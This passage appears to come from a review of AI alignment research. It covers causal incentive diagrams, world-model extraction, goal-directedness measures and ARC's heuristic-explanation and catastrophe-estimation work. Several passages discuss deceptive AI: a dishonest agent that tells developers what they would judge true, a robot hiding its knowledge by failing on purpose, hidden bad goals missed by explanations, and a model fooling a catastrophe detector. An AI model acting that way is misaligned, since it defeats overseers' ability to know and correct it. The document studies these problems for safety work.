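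Christiano raised another difficulty. In a common design called actor-critic, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward each will bring. If a designer treats only the predictor as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the world, even though the whole system learns to influence it. Kenton and colleagues agree that this diagram gives the wrong answer. A correct diagram either has two agents, which the single-agent criteria can't handle, or treats the whole system as a single agent.

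Kenton and colleagues propose finding the diagram by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a mouse usually finds cheese on the right. If experimenters move the cheese to the left and the mouse starts going left once it has learned of the change, that is evidence that the cheese matters to its choice. They give algorithms that make such changes one at a time, and prove that these algorithms recover the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally. They also conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to changes elsewhere, a condition that the badly trained click model violates.

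This is a good answer in principle, but someone still has to choose the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes its own measure, objects that the method can find an agent in one description of a system but not in an equivalent one, and that it is too theoretical to apply in practice. Changing how the world works and retraining a large language model to see what happens would also be extremely expensive.

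Even a correct diagram may not describe what a trained network pursues. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph and does not measure whether an incentive changes behaviour. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this distinction between incentives and behaviour. Under their definition, the training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts. The incentives are therefore pressures on training, and a network may respond to them imperfectly or keep behaviours from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a learned "character" might carry out hacks that training with MONA never rewarded.

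In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove a version of this objection. They consider an AI that answers questions about things its developers can't observe, such as whether the sun shone at a distant weather station. One possible agent reports what it believes, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, both agents can score perfectly, and their answers may differ only later, when the developers are mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is guaranteed to produce the honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is, and it doesn't rule out success for strategies that also examine the network's internals.

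## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world, and can its goals be measured?

Causal incentive analysis requires a correct causal diagram, which is hard to draw for a system that acts in a hospital or on the internet. Tom Everitt, who helped develop the graphical criteria, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned something equivalent to that diagram. In principle, an outsider could extract it by observing the agent's choices. Everitt and others have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal.

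### Agents that adapt to new environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent is told how its environment has changed and decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes. A change may fix a variable, shift it, or pick at random among several such changes. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as with a program that makes diagnoses. It excludes tasks where one decision is always best, and it can fail in environments so finely tuned that they have probability zero.

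The proof finds the mixture of changes at which the decision flips. For example, suppose a program scores 1 for correctly saying whether a patient is infected. An experimenter exposes the patient to a virus with probability q and otherwise ensures that the patient is uninfected. If exposure leads to infection with unknown probability p, the patient is infected with probability q·p, and the best answer changes to "infected" when q·p passes one half. If the program switches at q = 0.625, the experimenter can infer that p is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the experiment without the exposure shows whether exposure makes any difference.

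If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the error in the extracted model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out near-optimal decisions after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt tried the extraction on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden variables, and recovered the causal models from the decisions alone. But no real agent copes with every possible change to every variable, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the model.

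### Agents that pursue new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

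The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate p̂ of this probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this number from the robot's behaviour:

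1. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times.
2. Start with a small k. More than k openings is much more likely, so the robot raises its right arm.
3. Increase k until the robot raises its left arm instead. An optimal robot switches at k = 70, the median number of openings.
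4. Subtract one half and divide by 100, which gives an estimate of 0.695.

With δ = 0.2, the robot could switch anywhere from 69 to 71. These goals have a depth of 201, and the general formula guarantees an error below 0.052. Even if δ is close to 1, sufficiently long goals can make the error as small as the experimenter likes. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If the door opens only once in a thousand pushes, the same formula allows an error of 0.0035, so an estimate of zero would be within the bound. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about a rare accident, which could be what a safety engineer most wants to find out about.

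Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no such model. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever those effects were, so the agent's choices would place no limit on p.

They tested a simplified extraction method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table gives the mean error in the extracted probabilities.

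| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely improved extraction from the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had poor models to extract. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, yet extraction worked fairly well on average. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, then hidden that model from the extraction method. The experiment therefore supports the method but doesn't test whether agents that aren't built to learn a model acquire one anyway.

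### What follows for language models

A language model acting as an agent only partly meets these assumptions. It sees a small fraction of its environment, and some of its actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the requirement that the agent see everything and lets the agent be less general. But somebody would still have to show that a language model is competent at the long goals that the extraction uses.

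The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. It does not show that the network stores those rules in a readable form or plans with them, so it establishes less about the network's internals than the paper's title suggests. Interpretability researchers had already found more concrete evidence of an internal model. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello moves and found a representation of the board in its activations. When they edited that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The theorems help explain why capable networks would learn such representations.

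Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. Developers therefore can't rely on the extracted model if they doubt that the AI is pursuing the goal they gave it. A robot that wanted to hide what it knew about the door could switch arms at k = 50, and the experimenter would conclude that the door opens half the time. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the robot would be failing at goals it could achieve. For a cooperative language model, the obvious baseline is to ask it how often the door opens.

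### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular utility function with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. The degree of competence is set to whatever predicts the actions best. MEG is then

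MEG = average of [log(probability under the goal hypothesis) − log(probability under random choice)],

added up over the system's decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal hypothesis gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that chose at random. After ten decisions by the 80% mouse, the evidence would typically favour the goal hypothesis over random choice by about 7 to 1. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

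In small gridworld experiments, MEG fell, as it should, when the researchers made an agent's actions more random or enlarged the target area. Reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher considers. If the utility function may depend on the actions themselves, any predictable system gets the maximum score, because it can be described as wanting to do exactly what it does. For this reason, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that scoring a language model on its own text would be of little use.

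### Do language models use the abilities they have?

MEG can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that can't smell it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing a model's score with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

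For example, suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm. If the model's skill at measuring blocks should let it average 17.4 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice when it could gain 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/2.4 = 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In the tower task, each measurement had random errors of about 10%. In a second task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third, harder version also required them to build the towers while random actions replaced 20% of their own. A fourth task combined the other three. The researchers tested the necessary skills separately, then simulated how well each model would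 do if it applied them fully.

Most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation, so long conversations do not fully explain the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait.

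These models are now old, and the results may not apply to their successors. The method also measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt, but many safety concerns involve a goal that nobody put there. For example, a model trained to give short answers might stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity, and the method would count this as a lack of goal-directedness.

### Looking inside as well

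In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the network's activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to navigate to a goal square on fully visible grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with walls of varying density. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance.

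The researchers then trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations before it began to reason. The readings were right for about 70% of squares, and placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On the 11-by-11 grids, the small network was right for 76% of squares and a linear probe for 39%. The researchers used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes would have made sense if the grid had matched the map.

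| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid (%) | Moves that were best on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, since two of the four directions often both lead towards the goal. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did at all three sizes.

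Intervention gave weaker support. Replacing activations in a single layer at the probed positions did not change the model's behaviour. Replacements changed it only when made across all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The probes therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses the map they recovered. Probing is also a standard tool, and the researchers could have used it without the world-model theorems or MEG.

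### Is the goal in the agent or in the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is optimal, and the mouse could count as fully devoted to cheese. MEG scores the mouse 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid. This objection is weak if MEG measures evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way.

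Their objection about interacting agents is more serious. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the need for assumptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes that a system is goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few outcomes. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera also train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from activations, so the answer depends on which systems serve as examples.

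A measurement can depend on an observer's choices without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the reference point, but two people who use the same one will get the same speed. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the variables and the utility function will calculate the same MEG. The harder problem is that many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just food, and these goals would lead it to act differently in other situations.

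Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard in support of looking beyond behaviour, but one of their own behavioural experiments offers a better partial answer. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It could have done so whether its only aim was to reach the goal or it also tended to seek out keys. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. A well-chosen change to the environment can therefore distinguish between two candidate goals if researchers have already thought of both.

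## What is a heuristic explanation of a neural network?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will fail, even in ways that nobody has thought to test. A heuristic explanation is meant to describe the network's structure in the way needed to make this estimate. An algorithm would take the explanation as input, so it may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

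### A catastrophe too rare to sample

*Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that examines each output at length and marks it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for kinds of input that raise the average mark, and train the model to lower it. The detector may be too slow to check every output once the model is in use, so developers have to rely on the training to prevent catastrophic outputs.

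The average mark is hard to measure when catastrophes are rare. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when it has three properties, each with a probability of one in a million. If the properties are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each probability from a million samples and multiply the results, using 3 million samples in all. But this works only if they are right about the structure. If the three properties always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

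### Why a proof asks too much

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter but gave looser bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst-case effect of every interaction between the network's parts, even those unrelated to the behaviour being explained, and these worst cases add up.

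ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be zeros, but mathematicians have long considered this too hard to prove. They still expect it to be true, because they know of no reason for one digit to appear more often than another.

In a heuristic explanation, we likewise presume independence until we find an argument for a connection. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if x and x + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime for about one x in 190. But if x is odd, so is x + 2. This and similar connections raise the estimate by about 30%, to one in 145. The same presumption gives one in 190 for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong, because one of them is always even.

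The same kind of error can occur with circuits. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "A and B" and "B and C" are both true, and A, B and C are each independently true half the time. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that the output is 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when A, B and C are all true. A heuristic explanation of this circuit would include the fact that both conditions depend on B.

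### How much does an explanation explain?

ARC scores explanations by a method called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that happened to fit, plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

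| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The NOT gates in the circuit's two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| The AND and OR gates match too, so each half computes the opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

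The last explanation is complete, because either a statement or its negation is always true. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the complete explanation uses it.

The score resembles the Bayesian information criterion. It also handles memorised facts sensibly, since a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. ARC hoped that gradient descent could find explanations automatically by minimising total surprise.

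### Does every coincidence have a reason?

This approach assumes that explanations exist. ARC bases this assumption on the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. In a circuit with 30 bits in and 30 bits out, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs behave like random numbers, about a thousand of these inputs should give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that no such input exists by chance is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that a fast checking program can accept every circuit in which no such input exists, given suitable advice that is not too long. For 99% of random circuits, no advice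 would make the program accept. It may be wrong about the remaining 1%, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof.

Hilton explains that coincidences due to chance need no further explanation. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than that.

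A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts even this version. One difficult case is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and could not find one. This case doesn't refute the principle, since there may be a reason that nobody has noticed.

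### Attempts to define a good estimator

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that an ideal estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, its estimates should respect proofs, and giving it the same argument twice should not change its estimate.

They could not also require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator's initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator could usually succeed.

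*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. ARC illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, the best guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5. An estimator that could foresee this increase should have made it already. In symbols,

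G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a subset of Π.

This condition did not help much, because an estimator could satisfy it with a special rule for questions about itself, and because it implies little about an estimator whose code is unknown. ARC then tried requiring errors to average out over a known distribution of problems. But for one simple kind of problem, combining two easy estimates in the obvious way was as hard as problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. For another kind, the method could give a negative estimate for a sum of products of non-negative numbers. ARC rejected this version too, and in 2024 turned mostly to modelling the statistics of a network's activations.

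### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC turned from defining a perfect estimator to competing with random sampling. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the parameters an explanation no longer than roughly the list of parameters, that together meet three requirements. They must do so for any tolerance ε:

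- Speed: the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Accuracy: its expected squared error is no greater than that of 1/ε² random samples.
- Method: it is mechanistic, which roughly means that it reasons from the network's structure.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has to compete with 10,000 samples.

An explanation could meet these requirements by simply stating the average output. To prevent this, *Competing with sampling* divides each input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws the context at random, and the estimator must then satisfy

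average over c of (G − μ(c))² ≤ ε² · average over c of V(c),

where G is its estimate, μ(c) is the network's average output in context c, and V(c) is the variance of the output there. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation the size of the network could not list all the answers.

Reasoning might always be able to match the accuracy of sampling, though this may seem unlikely. Suppose reasoning suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If instead only ten input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, the explanation can list the ten bits and the estimator can check every combination.

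Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for safety. With a budget of 10 billion runs and a catastrophe whose probability is 10⁻¹⁸, the accuracy requirement allows an error of about 10⁻¹⁴, 10,000 times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would meet this requirement. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, even one with no useful structure, will do much better on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure, but the MSP does not guarantee this.

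### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but ARC researcher Mike Winer gives a rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of 0. If 100 tested inputs all give 1, random sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator uses 1 for those 100 inputs and still uses 0 for the other million or so, which gives an average of about 0.0001.

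That answer looks unreasonable if the network always outputs 1, but ARC expects that such a network would have a short explanation for always doing so, which would correct the estimate. The rule is useful when a network behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, because it stops the estimator from treating good test results as evidence about other inputs. The estimator can still choose at random which inputs to check.

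Hilton sees the MSP as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But nobody can yet prove or refute it as a whole, because ARC's researchers have to judge for themselves which algorithms count as mechanistic.

### Working through one layer

ARC's most developed mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation, which estimates a network's average output without running the network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants, which are all zero for a normal distribution, measure departures from it.

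Suppose a network has two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Neuron A receives the first input. Neuron B receives 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both replace negative numbers with zero. The calculation for this layer has three steps:

1. Apply the weights. The two neurons' totals each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact.
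2. Apply the activation function to each neuron separately. Treating each total as normal, which is exactly true in this layer, gives outputs with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
3. Update the covariance by multiplying it by the average slope of each neuron's activation function. The slope is 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones, so it averages 0.5, and the new covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

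The true covariance is 0.18. The shortcut in step 3 is more accurate when covariances are small, as they usually are in wide random networks. If the covariance had started at 0.06, the error would have been about 2%.

The same steps apply to the next layer. Suppose it has a neuron that subtracts B's output from A's and replaces negative results with zero. The variance of the difference is 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38, and treating the difference as normal gives an average output of 0.25. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.33. The true average is 0.18. Most of the remaining error comes from the difference not being normal, since it is exactly zero whenever A and B are both inactive, which happens about 35% of the time. Third-order and higher cumulants describe such departures from a normal distribution.

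ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* classifies the method as a deduction–projection estimator, which alternates between carrying out a step of the calculation and simplifying the result so that it doesn't grow too large. Here, the method simplifies by discarding the higher cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, but a full table of covariances has about 65,000 entries and one of third-order cumulants has about 17 million. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* therefore tracks higher orders only when they are needed to reach the required accuracy.

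In a network with random weights, the discarded cumulants are usually small. In a trained network they may be the largest, and *Competing with sampling* does not expect the method to work there on its own. An explanation could help by identifying the higher-order correlations that the estimator should track.

### Finding the explanation during training

The MSP does not provide a way to find explanations. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version, in which it conjectures that every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that takes a similar amount of compute. The explaining procedure would build up the explanation as the network learns. Training might then take twice as much compute, which *Competing with sampling* describes as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

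Studying the finished weights might not be enough to explain a network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like this, only someone who had watched the training could explain them. This is a worst-case argument, and ordinary training may hide much less. Needing to watch the training would also be a practical problem, because a company may build a new model by further training one it made years earlier, when no explaining procedure was running.

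In 2026 Winer described the steps that ARC hopes to combine:

1. Watch the training and detect new structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC has working estimators for some random networks, but Winer admits it has no non-trivial example of turning structure into advice that it fully understands. He says continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag".

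The former ARC researcher doubts that the search would find the explanations that matter. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The search might use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity before it reached anything about deception. ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs to decide what to explain, because a single explanation about as large as the network should help answer any typical question about it, and the estimator can handle unstructured details by spending more time on them. This plan is clearer than the old one and easier to prove wrong, but more ambitious, because the explanation must cover all the structure the network has learned.

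### Hidden goals and real data

Some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation can only include this as a fact about the data. But if explanations may contain unexplained facts, one such fact might be that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to. The explanation would then leave out a hidden bad goal, even if that goal were the real reason for the good behaviour. The former researcher thought this problem was the most likely reason ARC's project would fail.

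ARC's 2026 answer separates facts about the world from facts about computation. The rules of chess are fully known, so an explanation of a chess-playing network should account for everything it does, including how much losing a queen hurts its chances against a given opponent. When real data are involved, the explanation may assume facts about them, but these should be as simple as possible, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". This preference for simple facts should rule out assuming that a particular model always behaves well, because that assumption is about as complicated as the model itself.

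This is a good answer to the original worry, but ARC has not tested it. The former researcher had also argued that a hidden goal may not affect how well a model performs in training. If so, an explanation built to account for good performance could leave the goal out.

Another problem is that the MSP assumes inputs from a known distribution, such as random bits, and nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. Winer suggests using samples to learn a description of the inputs, then reasoning mechanistically about what the model does with them. He thinks learning from samples is safe here because, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data, nothing has shaped the inputs to fool the model's overseers, as training may have shaped the model. But a realistic description of the inputs would probably also be a trained network, which would need its own explanation. Winer says ARC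 has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector reports a catastrophe would be of little use if the model could fool the detector. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for inputs where a model gets a good result for an unusual reason. This was already a major aim when Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, one of Christiano's coauthors. Xu hoped that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would make it possible to define such anomalies.

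Suppose an AI manages a company's money and scores well in training because it makes sound investments. ARC would first look for an explanation of those good scores. When the AI scored well in a new situation, the estimator would predict the score using only the reasons in that explanation. If the predicted score was bad, the AI must have succeeded in some other way, perhaps by laundering money without the scoring system noticing, and ARC would flag the case.

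An unusual reason can also be innocent. The AI might have found a legal tax saving that never came up in training, and a detector that flagged every such case would be of little use. Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set mechanistic anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

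## Have heuristic explanations outperformed sampling on real networks?

ARC's estimators have clearly outperformed random sampling on wide networks with random weights, but the only trained network on which they have clearly done so has 10 parameters. A cruder method based on the same ideas was better than plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models, but in the original tests it did worse than methods that search for inputs that produce those outputs.

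### Wide networks before training

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC's researchers estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Running a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the expected squared error down to ε². Sampling therefore takes on the order of n²/ε² operations per layer.

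The researchers proved that cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics from layer to layer, can match sampling's error with the same amount of computation. A second version, which compresses the larger tables of statistics, takes time of order n/ε² for width n and error ε. At a width of 256, this would make it 256 times faster than sampling, ignoring constants. The theorems apply to the average over random weights, in networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The faster version also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

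The method works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so their sum is nearly normally distributed. The higher-order cumulants therefore shrink as the width n grows. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order K has a squared error of about 1/n^K.

The proofs don't show how wide a network has to be, so the researchers also tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They found the correct averages by running each network on about 17 billion samples, and they measured computation in arithmetic operations. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for 2 hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient for 4. For 8 hidden layers, versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order were less efficient than sampling. The researchers also tried a stronger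 baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The estimator is weaker on deep networks. Its squared error seems to grow as the number of layers to the power K, so doubling the depth multiplies the error by about 16 when K is 4. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The estimator also looks worse when the methods are compared by running time. It still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it often loses on this measure. The researchers attribute this to slow code that handles a small fraction of the operations. They expect better engineering to fix the problem, but they have not yet shown that it does.

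### What the error analysis contributed

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but a straightforward version of it would have performed worse than sampling. The researchers made two changes based on their analysis of the errors.

The first concerns variances. The average-slope shortcut for updating covariances is accurate only when they are small, and a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the error remains at any width. If a neuron's total has mean 0 and variance 1, replacing negative numbers with zero leaves a variance of 0.34, but the shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The improved estimator therefore calculates variances and similar higher-order quantities separately.

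The second change is that, when K is odd, the estimator also tracks one number that summarises the next order of cumulants. For example, an estimator that would otherwise track only means also tracks the average variance.

To check that these changes mattered, the researchers removed both. The error then stayed roughly constant as the networks got wider, instead of falling as 1/n^K, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. This is good evidence that theory guided the algorithm's design. ARC adds that it found these details only because it was trying to beat sampling.

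### Events too rare to sample

The researchers then turned to the problem that interests ARC most. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if its neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, and gave the estimator about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take.

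With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even at 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every baseline until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

The second-best method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third-order cumulant of each neuron's total, then applied the same formula for the threshold. So part of the gain over plain sampling comes from extrapolating from these statistics, and the rest from calculating them more accurately from the weights. Even the full method is still far from reaching the probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in ARC's example of a catastrophe.

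### What changes when training begins

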